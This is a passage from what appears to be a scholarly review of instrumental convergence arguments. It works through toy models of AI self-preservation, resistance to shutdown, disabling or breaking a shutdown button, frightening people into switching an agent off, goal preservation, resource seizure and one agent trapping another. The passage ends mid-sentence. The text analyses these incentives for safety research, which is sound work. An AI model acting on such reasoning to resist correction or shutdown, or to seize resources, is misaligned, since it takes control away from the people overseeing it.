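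Adding Dreamland would do little to make an agent safer. An agent that wants to deliver parcels does not start wanting to count sheep because that option has been added. The theorem implies otherwise for "most" agents only because it covers reward functions over the enlarged set of states, and gives an agent that values a particular way of counting sheep the same weight as one that values a room. Defenders therefore do better to say that agents would value all the states of Dreamland alike, whereas rooms differ in ways that goals are often about, such as what is in them. That may well be right, but the argument then depends on a premise about goals rather than on the number of states.

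In another of Thorstad's examples, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two values gives an agent who prefers robbery. If we add blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, 18 of the 24 permutations favour a crime, and with 99 crimes on the list, 99 per cent would. But he does not become more likely to commit a crime as the list gets longer. He calls permutations "motivationally inert" because an agent acts on its own values, not on rearrangements of them. The rearrangements would be relevant if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them, but whether it could depends on how it learned its values.

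The comparison is not quite fair, because we know a lot about human beings and may know nothing about the goals of some future machine. But ignorance does not make the length of the list a better guide, because anyone can lengthen it by counting robbery on a Monday and robbery on a Tuesday as different crimes.

### Goals about whole histories

So far, the robot's goals have been about where it ends up. A goal can also be about everything that happens on the way, including the agent's own actions, and this can make an even bigger difference.

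Suppose a robot controls a lamp through a cable. Its first command either unplugs the cable or leaves it in. It then sends ten more commands, each "on" or "off". The lamp responds if the cable is in and otherwise stays dark, though the robot still sends its commands. The robot can see both the lamp and the cable. If each outcome's utility is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, every outcome is equally likely to be the best.

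| What the goal is about | Outcomes with the cable in | Outcomes with it unplugged | Probability of leaving the cable in |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final state of the lamp and cable | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| Everything the robot sees | 1,024 | 1 | 99.9% |
| Everything the robot sees and does | 1,024 | 1,024 | 50% |

Ten commands can produce 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different sequences of light and dark, so if the robot's goal is about everything it sees, it almost always leaves the cable in. If its goal is also about what it does, every sequence of commands is a different outcome, even in the dark. Then for each agent that leaves the cable in, there is another that unplugs it, with the utilities of the cable-in and unplugged histories swapped. The bias toward leaving the cable in disappears, although the robot, lamp and cable are the same.

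We can get the same result with rewards attached to states by including a log of past commands in each state's description.

However, the bias remains if shutting down stops the robot from acting at all. A halted robot sends no commands, so there is only one possible history after shutdown, compared with 1,024 if it stays on. This is an instance of the bias Gallow found towards acts that lead to more choices later, which remains even though his worlds include what the agent did. Unplugging the cable, by contrast, takes away the robot's influence over the lamp but leaves it with just as many choices. So when goals are this detailed, a random agent favours having more choices, but is indifferent on average to whether those choices affect anything else.

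With goals this detailed, as in Gallow's grand worlds, any behaviour is optimal for some goal, even unplugging the cable and then sending meaningless commands forever. *A simple toy coherence theorem*, an essay on what it takes for choices to be consistent, describes a similar problem with rewards. At each step, we can make the reward for whatever the system does so large that it outweighs everything that comes later. The essay avoids this by setting the reward to zero at every step before the last, so that the system values only the final state. Consistency then rules out some behaviour, because an action can only be worth taking for what it leads to.

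People disagree about whether capable systems will have goals about outcomes in this sense. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, calls a system goal-directed if it consistently does whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. The arguments about exploitation and consistent preferences lead some people to expect that advanced AI will become goal-directed. The AI researcher Rohin Shah had argued against this, and Grace replies that there is at least a force towards goal-directedness. This force cannot come from the definition of expected utility, since the robot with the unplugged cable already maximises expected utility. It would have to come from how people build and select systems. If there is such a force, we have more reason to use the first two rows of the table than the third. But we would still need to know whether an agent cares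 about the final state or about everything it sees, because the probability of unplugging the cable is over 300 times higher in the first case.

### Weighting goals by simplicity

Most utility functions over the robot's 2,048 histories are long lists of unrelated numbers, and few resemble anything we would call a goal. An obvious remedy is to give simpler goals more weight. One way is to give each goal a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, where L is the number of bits in the shortest computer program that specifies it.

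This weakens the argument from permutations. Suppose a goal favours shutdown, and swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for any of N rooms gives N goals that favour staying on. Under an ordinary count, these goals outnumber the original N to 1. To specify one of them, we can take the program for the original goal, add an instruction to swap shutdown with a room, which takes c bits, and then name the room, which takes about log₂ N bits. Each swapped goal is therefore guaranteed only about 2⁻ᶜ/N times the original's weight, and all N together are guaranteed only about 2⁻ᶜ times that weight. If c is 10, this is about a thousandth. Adding more rooms doesn't raise this minimum, because naming each room then takes more bits.

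These are only minimum weights, since some of the swapped goals may have much shorter programs of their own. Agents with simple goals may still tend to stay on, but we can no longer prove that by counting permutations.

In other ways, simplicity helps the case for convergence. A simple goal usually assigns similar values to similar outcomes, because it takes fewer bits to give one number for "off" than separate numbers for nine parking bays. This supports the view that few agents would care about the differences between the states in Dreamland. Simplicity also breaks the exact tie in the third row of the lamp table. "Keep the lamp lit" and "make the lamp flicker" are both short goals, and each requires the cable.

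But "unplug the cable" is short too, and a robot that only wants to alternate between its two commands doesn't need the cable at all. The result depends on which goals are shortest, and that depends on the programming language. Switching from one general-purpose language to another changes the length of the shortest program by at most some fixed number of bits, whatever the goal. This hardly matters for long programs, but it can matter a great deal for short ones, since a ten-bit change multiplies or divides a goal's weight by about 1,000. Simplicity therefore restores convergence only if the language makes goals about the world outside the agent easy to express, and choosing such a language needs as much justification as choosing how to divide outcomes.

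### Whether the physical world supplies a division

A defender of the theorems could say that the environment's structure limits how we can divide outcomes. Turner and colleagues use symmetries in the environment to derive the tendency to seek power. A robot can move between rooms only while it is on, and giving the off state nine names does not change this.

That is a good answer when the extra states are only names, or when the robot can't control which of them it ends up in, but it does not answer the Dreamland objection. If Dreamland ran on a computer, its states would be physically different arrangements of the computer's memory, and the robot could choose among them. Counting physical states can also produce strange results. Suppose the robot has the same memory in Dreamland as in the three rooms, except that Dreamland adds two bits. Two bits have four possible settings, so there are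 four states in Dreamland for every three in the rooms. If the robot is patient, can keep its memory in any state it likes, and is equally likely to prefer any of these states, the two extra bits are enough to make it choose Dreamland over the three rooms with probability 4/7.

A more detailed physical description can remove the bias. Every command the robot sends leaves some trace, such as a little heat in its circuits. If two different pasts can never lead to exactly the same present, a complete description of the final state contains the whole history, including the commands that the unplugged robot sent in the dark. This is the case in the third row of the lamp table, where there is no bias. To recover the bias, we have to ignore the heat and consider only the lamp. That is sensible if agents care about lamps and not about traces of heat, but we cannot learn from physics whether they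 do.

Tarsney's result about inclusion, where one branch offers everything another does and more, doesn't depend on counting outcomes. It doesn't need symmetry, only some probability that the agent strictly prefers the extra lottery. In the example where a hall leads to rooms A and B and a corridor leads only to A, dividing room A into 100 positions doesn't affect the hall's advantage, as long as the robot can reach all 100 by either route. But the advantage is no longer guaranteed if the robot might care which route it took.

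To apply this result, we therefore have to know which differences between outcomes an agent might care about, but not how likely it is to care about each one. When one branch contains a copy of the other only after we relabel the outcomes, as with the rooms and the shutdown state, we also need a reason to think an agent is as likely to want one outcome as another.

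## When self-preservation and goal preservation follow, and when they do not

If we fix an agent's goal, we don't have to decide how to count possible goals. A short calculation is then often enough to show whether self-preservation or goal preservation follows. But each calculation depends on one or two assumptions, and changing them can lead the agent to give up its life instead of protecting it.

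### What death is worth

AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent. It considers every environment that a computer program could describe, gives simpler ones more weight, and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run it. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) examines how such an agent would treat its own death, defined as the point after which it perceives nothing and does nothing. The probabilities AIXI gives to its possible next perceptions can add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the agent's estimate of the probability that it is about to die.

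The agent receives no rewards after death, so death is implicitly worth 0. Suppose the discount rate is 0.9 and the agent receives the same reward at every step while it lives. If the reward is +1, staying alive is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, so the agent avoids death. If the reward is −1, staying alive is worth −10, so the agent takes its first opportunity to die.

This is surprising because subtracting a constant from every reward usually doesn't change how an agent ranks its policies. In an ordinary MDP that runs forever, every policy loses the same amount. Here, the subtraction lowers the rewards of living but leaves death at 0. If we model death as a state that also loses 2 at every step, living is worth −10 and death −20, so the agent again prefers to live. We therefore cannot deduce that a reward maximiser will try to survive without knowing how the value of living compares with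 the value of being dead.

When rewards vary, the discount rate matters too. An agent might receive −1 at each of its first three steps and +1 at every later step. With a discount rate of 0.9, living is worth about 4.6, so the agent endures the bad start. With a discount rate of 0.5, living is worth −1.5, so the agent prefers to die at once.

Even an agent that wants to live may take few precautions. For example, an agent might start out thinking that its environment is equally likely to be safe or to carry a 10 per cent chance of death at each step. After surviving 20 steps, it thinks the 
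probability that the environment is dangerous is about 11 per cent, and after 50 steps about 0.5 per cent. It reaches the same figures if the environment really is dangerous, because it can never observe its own death. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of the risk falls towards zero along the path it actually follows, whether or not that path is safe. It may still believe that other actions, such as walking off a cliff, would kill it, because it gets no evidence that they are harmless if it never takes them.

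### A human with an off switch

The AI researcher Stuart Russell sums up the usual argument for self-preservation as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, tests this argument with a simple model. A robot wants whatever its user wants but is unsure what that is. It is considering a single act, and it can bypass the user and act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, the user either lets it proceed or switches it off.

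Suppose the act is worth +5 to the user with probability 0.6 and −5 with probability 0.4, and the user knows which:

- act at once: 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × (−5) = 1
- switch itself off: 0
- wait: 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 0 = 3

The robot waits because the user will switch it off only if the act would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never does worse by waiting for a user who always decides correctly, and does strictly better if it thinks the act could do either good or harm.

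If the user makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth 3 − 5e. That is more than 1 only if e is below 0.4, which is also the probability that the robot would be wrong to act. Since the possible gain and loss are the same size here, the decision should go to whoever is less likely to get it wrong. A robot that is 99 per cent sure the act is good waits only for a user who errs less than one time in 100. A robot that is certain the act is good gains nothing by waiting, even for an infallible user, and acts without waiting for a fallible one. Sometimes we want a robot to bypass its user. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give its passenger an off switch.

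They also derive a formula for the case where the robot's beliefs about the value of the act follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting over the robot's next best option is

σ² × S − |μ| × C

where C is the probability that the user overrules the robot's best guess, and S is the average rate at which the user becomes more likely to permit the act as its value rises. A user who flips a coin has an S of zero, and the robot then has no more reason to leave the switch working than to stand in a thunderstorm. The advantage also disappears as the robot becomes more certain. Designers could keep the robot unsure, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that giving it more doubt than the evidence warrants makes it less useful.

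Later models relax some of these assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice still depends on only five statistics. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the user sends the robot messages about their preferences, and the robot is uncertain because it has to learn those preferences from the messages. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that in their game the robot can learn about its objective only from the user's decision. If it could find out another way whether the act was good, it could disable the switch, investigate, and then decide for itself. In the example above, that would also be worth 3, which is better than waiting for a user who sometimes errs.

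Even an infallible reasoner may be the wrong one to decide if they lack information. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, imagine an assistant that has obtained some code for deleting a user's files. The user knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and the assistant knows which kind of code it has, but neither knows both. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

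| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, a user with version 1.0 should refuse, because running unknown code is worth −1 on average, and a user with version 2.0 should agree. Always asking is therefore worth (0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1 on average over the four combinations of version and code. The assistant does better if it runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, which is worth (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So it sometimes bypasses a perfectly rational user whose goals it shares.

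If the assistant could tell the user which kind of code it had, always deferring would be worth 2 and be the best policy. But Garber and colleagues prove that only partly closing the gap between what the two know, by giving the user more information or the assistant less, can make the assistant defer less often.

### Goals that need the agent

The off-switch robot can welcome a veto because the veto may correct it. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) instead considers an agent that doesn't expect human intervention to correct its goal or its mistakes in pursuing it. If the goal requires the agent to keep operating for some time, an earlier shutdown makes success less likely. This argument applies to each such goal separately, so it doesn't need a distribution over goals. Clark therefore offers it as a reply to Gallow, who found no general bias towards survival among agents with random desires.

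The inference is valid, but it depends mostly on the condition that the goal requires this agent to keep operating. This condition excludes goals that something else could achieve and goals that the agent has already achieved. Clark also concedes that we can't make a prediction from the direction of an incentive without knowing its size.

A delivery robot has a 0.9 chance of delivering its parcel, and its manufacturer wants to switch it off and send a newer model with a 0.95 chance. If the robot's goal is that the parcel arrives, it should cooperate. If the newer model's chance were only 0.8, the robot would have a reason to resist, but only if resisting lowered its own chance of success by less than 0.1. A robot whose goal is to deliver the parcel itself would resist in both cases, since a delivery by another robot is worth nothing to it. The two robots behave differently only when someone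 offers a replacement, so we could watch them make thousands of deliveries without learning which goal each has.

The replacement must also share the robot's goal. If the robot thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the newer model will ignore this parcel, the probability of delivery after a handover is 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76, and the robot should try to stay on.

An agent may lose its reason to survive once its task is done. After Gallow's milk machine has brought the milk, it can do nothing more for its goal, so it has no reason to care whether anyone turns it off. However, Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, describe how an agent might carry on after finishing, as Bostrom's paperclip-maker does when it keeps checking its 32 paperclips. They call this entrenchment and trace it to three assumptions: the agent maximises expected utility, it never becomes completely certain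 of anything that could be otherwise, and its goal is to reach or exceed a target, so overshooting does no harm.

An agent whose goal is to make at least 1,000 paperclips may be 99.999 per cent sure that it has succeeded. If staying on would let it fix half of the possible failures, survival raises its chance of success by five in a million. This is a reason to resist shutdown, but even a one-in-100,000 chance that resisting would ruin a good batch would outweigh it. If the goal is exactly 1,000 paperclips, making spares is counterproductive, though the agent could still keep recounting. If the goal is 1,000 paperclips by the end of the year, nothing the agent does the following January can help, unless it is unsure of the date.

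### Agents that want to be shut down

Goldstein and Robinson suggest building AIs whose only final goal is their own shutdown. To make such an AI useful, its developers would put obstacles between it and shutdown, and remove them once it had done some work. They might lock the shutdown button in a safe that the AI could open only by hacking or by completing tasks to earn the key. An AI that learned to hack would open the safe and switch itself off before using the skill for anything else. Martin and colleagues had proposed something similar, using negative rewards to make an agent destroy itself when it became capable enough.

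Such an agent has no reason to survive once it can shut down safely, however capable it is. It also can't entrench itself after succeeding, because by then it no longer exists. Goldstein and Robinson add that it can't wrongly believe it has succeeded, since any agent thinking about the question is still running.

The agent may still have dangerous instrumental goals before it shuts down. Suppose pressing the button works with probability 0.95, and people will never let the agent try again if it fails. It could raise the probability to 0.999 by first disabling everyone who might interfere, but they might stop it and keep it running forever. Disabling them is worthwhile only if the chance that they stop it is below about 5 per cent. Goldstein and Robinson think that just pressing the button would usually be more reliable. This seems plausible for an agent that can easily reach the button, but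 it depends on the probabilities, and a very powerful agent might be more likely to succeed in disabling everyone.

Impatience is another problem, because it can make frightening people more attractive to the agent than working. If the work takes 100 steps and the discount factor is 0.99 per step, being shut down at the end is worth about 0.37 as much as being shut down immediately. Frightening people into switching it off within five steps, with a 90 per cent chance of success, would be worth about 0.86. A sufficiently patient agent would do the work if it trusted people to shut it down afterwards. Goldstein and Robinson discuss the danger that shutdown-seeking agents will manipulate people, but argue that it is not so serious.

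An agent that wants only a temporary shutdown might first set up defences so that nobody can disable it permanently while it is off. An agent that learns to value pressing its shutdown button, rather than the shutdown itself, has a reason to disconnect the button and keep pressing it.

In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) develops the proposal by giving the AI a secondary goal of being helpful, which it pursues while it can't reach the button. He suggests arranging for many dangerous abilities to let the AI shut itself down immediately. For example, the developers could tell the AI that visiting a certain public website once will shut it down, so that if it gained unrestricted internet access, it would go there first. But he warns that the AI might launch other powerful systems before shutting down, to make sure that it stayed off. An AI whose decision rule treats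 its own behaviour as evidence of what similar AIs will do may also stay on long enough to help them shut down, since its helping them would be a sign that they will help it.

### Thornley's theorems

A goal of shutting down isn't much use if we want an agent that works normally until we choose to stop it. The shutdown problem is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves three theorems about why this is hard, which apply to a wider class of agents than expected utility maximisers.

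The first connects preferences with actions. The agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to get someone to press it. Each choice affects only the probability that somebody presses the button, not what happens afterwards in either case. Thornley proves that, under certain conditions, an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent anyone from pressing it, and an agent that prefers the opposite will try to get someone to press it. One condition is that the agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on which other options are available. Another is that the agent plans by predicting what it will choose later.

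The second theorem suggests that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences. Suppose an agent is indifferent between delivering three parcels in a one-day run and five in a two-day run. If the longer run would deliver six parcels instead, the agent prefers it and has a reason to prevent the button from being pressed. If the longer run would deliver only four, the agent prefers the shorter run and has a reason to get someone to press the button. It leaves the button alone only when it is indifferent between the two runs.

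Thornley's third theorem is that patient agents will give up utility at an earlier time to influence the button later, and that more patient agents will give up more. If an expected utility maximiser values continued operation at 10 and shutdown at 4, cutting the chance of a press from 0.5 to 0.1 is worth 2.4 to it. If it has to act ten steps in advance, it would give up to about 0.84 with a discount factor of 0.9, and up to about 2.2 with a discount factor of 0.99. This is awkward for developers, since patience also makes an agent better at long tasks.

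Thornley intends the theorems to guide the search for solutions, because an agent that reliably leaves the button alone must violate at least one of their conditions. He says that, from a cursory look, he sees no condition where violating it would clearly help and developers could clearly train a useful agent to do so.

### Preferences between runs of the same length

Thornley proposes giving up completeness and building an agent with preferential gaps. It would have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is everything that happens from the start of a run until shutdown. It would prefer four parcels in one day to three, and eight in two days to seven. But it would have a gap between any one-day run and any two-day run, so adding a parcel to one of them would not create a preference.

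These preferences alone don't determine how the agent should choose when it doesn't know how long it will run. Under one rule that fits them, the agent compares its options separately for each length and rejects any option that is worse than another for every length.

| | Parcels if it runs for one day | Parcels if it runs for two days | Chance of a two-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 3 | 8 | 50% |
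| Spend time blocking the button | 2 | 7 | 90% |
| Take a shortcut that damages the button | 4 | 9 | 90% |

If only the first two options are available, an agent that maximises the expected number of parcels blocks the button, since that gives it 6.5 parcels on average instead of 5.5. Using this rule, Thornley's agent leaves the button alone, because blocking leaves it with one parcel fewer whichever day it stops. Clark acknowledges that his argument, which assumes complete preferences, does not cover such an agent.

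The same rule leads the agent to take the shortcut if it can. It doesn't aim to damage the button, but it gives no weight to keeping the button working. If it could block the button without giving anything up, it would have no preference about whether to do so, and might do it by chance. If the button broke, the agent wouldn't give up a parcel to repair it. Thornley notes that his requirement is narrower than what AI safety researchers call corrigibility, which also requires an agent to let people modify it, repair the button, and pass these traits on to any agents it creates.

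An agent's helpers could cause similar trouble. If the agent cares about parcels that arrive after its own shutdown, and can build a machine that will keep delivering them, it can improve a one-day run without making the run longer. Its preferences about its own trajectories don't stop it from building the machine, so the deliveries might continue after people switch off the agent.

A commenter on *the shutdown problem three theorems*, an online discussion of Thornley's results, suggested instead that we train the AI to follow instructions, including instructions to shut down, and saw no conflict between shutdown and that goal. This is right if the goal is to obey the latest instruction. But an agent that wants to complete as many instructions as possible has a reason to stop people from telling it to shut down. It would be hard to be sure which of these goals training had produced, and Thornley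 took up the shutdown problem because giving AIs the goals we want may be difficult.

### Keeping one's goals

An agent that survives with different goals may do no more to achieve its original goals than if it had shut down, and it may work against them. Suppose an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible has made 50, and its owners will either switch it off or reprogram it to destroy paperclips. It should prefer being switched off, because that leaves the 50 paperclips intact. In this case, goal preservation follows from the agent's goal but self-preservation does not.

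Gallow describes a case in which goal preservation also fails. An agent repeatedly chooses between two buttons and currently wants only to press the left one as many times as possible. Pressing the left button makes it want only to press the right one as many times as possible, and pressing the right button makes it want only to press the left. If it always presses the button it wants to press at the time, it alternates, and in ten presses it hits the left button five times. It could keep its present goal by pressing the right button every time, but then it would never press the left one. It therefore serves its present goal best by letting that goal change, because the act it wants to perform also changes the goal.

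Cases like this are unusual, and Gallow argues that random agents will often be biased towards keeping their desires. In his example, the agent first decides whether to change its desires and then chooses between prizes a and b. If it changes its desires, it will choose a.

If the agent cares only about the prize, its decision is like the robot's choice between the hall with two rooms and the corridor with one. An agent that prefers b keeps its desires, and an agent that prefers a is indifferent. On the same assumptions as before, three in four agents therefore keep their desires.

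Gallow shows that the bias remains if the agent may also care about whether its desires change. It then compares three outcomes, which are prize a with new desires, prize a with its old desires, and prize b with its old desires. Changing its desires leads to the first outcome, while keeping them lets it choose the better of the other two. If the three utilities are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, the agent keeps its desires two times in three. If the agent thinks its new desires are equally likely to favour either prize, that figure rises slightly, to about 70 per cent when the utilities follow a bell curve.

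In these examples, an agent that keeps its desires also keeps a choice that it can make by its present standards. Without that choice, the bias towards keeping its desires disappears. If the agent gets prize a whether or not it changes its desires, it is equally likely to prefer either course. The bias can also reverse. Suppose other agents will deal with the agent only if it agrees to change. If it keeps its desires, it gets prize a, but if it agrees to change, it can pick one of three new sets of desires, each of which leads to a different prize. If its utilities for the prizes are drawn independently from the same distribution, it keeps its old desires only one time in four. Gallow stresses that the result depends on the decision the agent faces, though he expects the mechanism to favour keeping one's desires in many other decisions.

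He also notes that an agent that wants to keep its desires may not let people shut it down to change them. The robot in the off-switch game has less reason to object, because its final goal is to do what its user wants, and its more specific aims are only estimates of what that is. If the user says they want tea, not coffee, the robot revises an estimate and serves the same final goal better. But if somebody tries to make it serve a different user, it has the same reason to resist as the paperclip-maker does.

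## Resource acquisition and the presence of other agents

An agent could protect its existence and goals without disturbing people who leave it alone, but if it also seeks resources, it may come into conflict with them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) built a mathematical model of this argument in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* and concluded that, under very general assumptions, "intelligent rational agents will tend to seize all available resources".

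### A world divided into regions

The model divides the universe into separate regions, each with its own state. At every step the agent chooses an action for each region, and the region's next state depends only on that action and its present state. The agent also has a pool of resources that it can distribute among the regions. Some actions require particular resources, and an action may use resources up, return them or produce new ones. Whatever the agent doesn't assign to a region stays in the pool. A resource can be energy, matter, a technology or the means of travelling to a region that the agent cannot yet affect.

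The agent can take any number of steps before it halts. Its total utility is the sum of the utilities it gets from the final state of each region. The model's special assumption about goals is that utility is added up over regions in this way. Only the final state counts, although Tarsney groups this model with others that assume a discounted sum of rewards.

An agent is indifferent to a region if it values all the region's possible states equally. Anything it does there is for the sake of other regions. Suppose it can take a series of actions in such a region that returns all the resources it uses and produces some new ones, without tying up anything it needs elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call this a cheap lunch. They give the example of solar panels, which repay the energy spent on making them. (Strictly, this fits their definition only if the panels repay the energy within a single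 step, because every step has to return what it used.)

They prove that every optimal strategy extracts resources from the region if the new resources would let the agent achieve more in other regions. An optimal agent can therefore leave those resources alone only if extracting them does not yield more than it uses, or if they would not help with anything the agent cares about. If the resources would neither help nor hurt, at least one optimal strategy extracts them, but others may not. A further theorem shows that an agent that cares a little about the region still extracts resources if the gain elsewhere is greater than the most it could lose in the region.

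"Extracting" here means taking any action that adds resources to the agent's pool, which includes accepting a gift but not destroying a city for no gain.

### The Bit Universe

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the theorems with a toy world in which each region is a row of bits. Each bit is 1, 0 or X, where X means used up. The agent can burn a 1 or a 0, which gives it one unit of energy and permanently turns the bit into an X. The agent can also spend a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0. The agent wants as many 1s as possible, though it may care more about some regions than others.

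Suppose an agent wants 1s in its home region, which contains the bits 0000, and is indifferent to a neighbouring region, which contains 1011. Using only its home region, it can burn two bits to turn the other two into 1s. If it burns the four neighbouring bits instead, it can turn all four home bits into 1s, so it does. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that such an agent burns all the bits, or all but one, in a region it is indifferent to, provided that the other regions contain at least as many 0s as this region has bits.

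Caring about the neighbouring region may not stop the agent from burning it. If the agent values a 1 there at 0.4 and a 1 at home at 1, it still burns all four bits. If it values a neighbouring 1 at 0.9, it burns the 0 and one of the 1s. Benson-Tilsen and Soares compare the neighbouring region to the part of the universe where humans live. They conclude that a powerful agent would either strip it for resources or rearrange it to suit its own values, which are unlikely to match ours. But an agent would leave the region untouched if it valued doing so enough. In this example, it would have to value that at more than 2, since burning the neighbouring bits gives it only two extra 1s.

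The proviso about the number of 0s ensures that the agent always has more to do than its resources allow. If the home region were already 1111, the agent would have no use for energy and so no reason to burn anything.

Several other assumptions also favour seizing resources:

- The agent knows exactly what each action will do, so an attempt to seize something never fails unexpectedly.
- Delay costs nothing.
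- Resources never do any harm, and unused ones keep indefinitely.
- What the agent does in one region affects the others only through its pool of resources, so nobody can retaliate elsewhere.
- The agent stands outside the world it acts on, so nothing can damage it unless the modeller adds a special rule.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their model is simple. They say it is not suited to predicting when an agent with limited knowledge and computing power would start to behave this way, and that it deals with other agents only by assuming that the agent can predict their actions.

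### When more resources are not worth having

The model allows for goals that can be fully met, because an agent can assign any utilities to the states of a region. If the agent in the example wants at least two 1s at home, it doesn't need to burn any neighbouring bits. If it wants at least three, it has to burn two of them but has no reason to burn the other two. The theorem about indifferent regions is still true for these agents, but extra resources soon stop improving the result, and then the theorem's condition no longer holds.

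Uncertainty can give an agent with a modest goal a reason to continue, as with the agent that keeps checking its 32 paperclips. How far it goes depends on diminishing returns and costs. Suppose an agent is certain to fail without equipment, and each unit of equipment halves its chance of failure. The first unit raises its chance of success by 0.5, the second by 0.25 and the sixth by about 0.016. If success is worth 1 and each unit costs 0.01, the agent stops after six. If each unit costs a tenth of that, the agent acquires only three more, and if equipment is free, it never stops acquiring it.

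The Future of Life Institute's *From the MIRI Blog*, which summarises the model, describes agents as extracting resources only if the resources are more useful than what the agents must spend to extract them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think it implausible that this expense would protect the Earth, because every square metre of land receives about ten million joules of sunlight a day. The physicist Frank Tipler had suggested that powerful agents would leave us alone because resources are so abundant. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that an agent with plenty of energy elsewhere could still take ours as well. This is right if each extra joule is as useful as the last, but if returns diminish, abundance elsewhere weakens the agent's reason to take our resources. An agent that has already collected six units of equipment in the asteroid belt has no reason to spend 0.01 on a seventh from Earth, however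 much it could find there.

Urgent goals leave little time to gather resources. Gallow's milk-delivery machine is an extreme case, but ordinary discounting has the same effect. Suppose an agent can finish a task now for a reward of 1, or spend ten steps gathering resources and then get a reward of 2. With a discount factor of 0.99, waiting is worth about 1.81, so the agent gathers resources first. With a discount factor of 0.9, waiting is worth about 0.70, so it starts the task at once. If gathering took one step, the agent would do it first with either discount factor. Whether the agent gathers resources first therefore depends on how urgent the goal is compared with how quickly it can acquire them.

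Keeping resources can also be expensive. A spare part that has a 5 per cent chance of saving a job worth 10 is worth 0.5 on average, so an agent should not keep it if storage costs 0.6. A large stockpile may need guards too, and it may alarm the neighbours.

### When power is a contest

An agent can gain power without taking it from another. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza. They all like mushrooms and green peppers, but they are so meek that if any of them suggested other toppings, the rest would agree. Each can therefore bring about any outcome, so each has absolute power in Tarsney's sense.

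This works because Tarsney measures a person's power by what they can achieve given how the others will actually behave. If two of the friends wanted different toppings and refused to give way, they could not both get what they wanted. Tarsney suggests that power is then at least partly rivalrous, because I have the power to get my way only if you lack the power to stop me. We can make this precise for power that does not depend on anyone's cooperation. If Ann can guarantee mushrooms with probability 0.7 whatever Bob does, Bob cannot guarantee a pizza without mushrooms with probability above 0.3, because otherwise the two probabilities would add up to more than 1 when both did their best.

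Tarsney leaves open when exactly agents have reason to disempower one another. The AI Alignment Forum essay *game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility* describes results about Turner and colleagues' POWER in two extreme cases. In a constant-sum game, where one player's gain is always the others' loss, POWER is provably scarce, meaning roughly that the players cannot all have a lot of it. In a common-payoff game, where everyone receives the same payoff, there is a partial result that POWER is not scarce.

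Most agents would have goals that are neither opposed nor identical. Harris and Suo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, simulated two agents with unrelated goals in a 31-cell maze. Agent H represents a human, and agent A represents a powerful AI. They trained H on many reward functions while A moved at random. They then froze H's policies and trained A, whose rewards were drawn independently of H's, to do as well as possible against each policy. This setup is meant to represent an AI that learns so much faster than people that they seem to it to be standing still.

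Harris and Suo calculated each agent's POWER for every combination of positions, using H's frozen policies to work out how well H would do. They then correlated the two agents' POWER. A negative correlation means that positions good for one agent tend to be bad for the other.

| Discount rate | Agents can share a cell | Agents cannot share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (short-sighted) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
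| 0.99 (far-sighted) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

The correlation was negative in all four cases, although neither agent's goal was to harm the other. Harris and Suo call this instrumental misalignment by default. In an earlier experiment on a 3 × 3 grid, the correlation was also negative for unrelated goals, but it was exactly 1 when both agents always received the same rewards.

Preventing the agents from sharing a cell had opposite effects on short-sighted and far-sighted agents. Short-sighted agents got in each other's way when they were adjacent, and both lost POWER, so they had a common interest in staying apart. If A was far-sighted, it could trap H in a dead-end corridor by standing at the entrance, and A had the most POWER when it was close enough to do this. Harris and Suo were surprised by how abruptly this effect appeared once the discount rate rose above about 0.9.

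These results depend heavily on how Harris and Suo assigned rewards. Each agent receives a separate random reward for every combination of positions, so it cares about the other agent's position as much as its own. When A moves, it changes the rewards available to H, even if the two can walk through each other. If each agent cared only about its own position and they could share a cell, neither agent's POWER would depend on where the other was, and the correlation would be zero. The trap is probably valuable to A for much the same reason, since it lets A control something its own rewards depend on. The experiments therefore show that agents with unrelated goals can conflict when those goals concern the same things, but not that unrelated goals are enough by themselves to cause conflict.

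A's high POWER near the corridor also does not mean that A would usually trap H, just as the lookout's high POWER did not mean that most agents would go there.

### Seizing or trading

Even when two agents want the same resources, they may do better to trade than to fight. Suppose an agent can try to seize a mine, which gives it the whole output with probability p and otherwise nothing. Or it can trade with the owners and receive 0.8 of the output for certain. Its choice depends on how much it values 0.8 compared with the whole:

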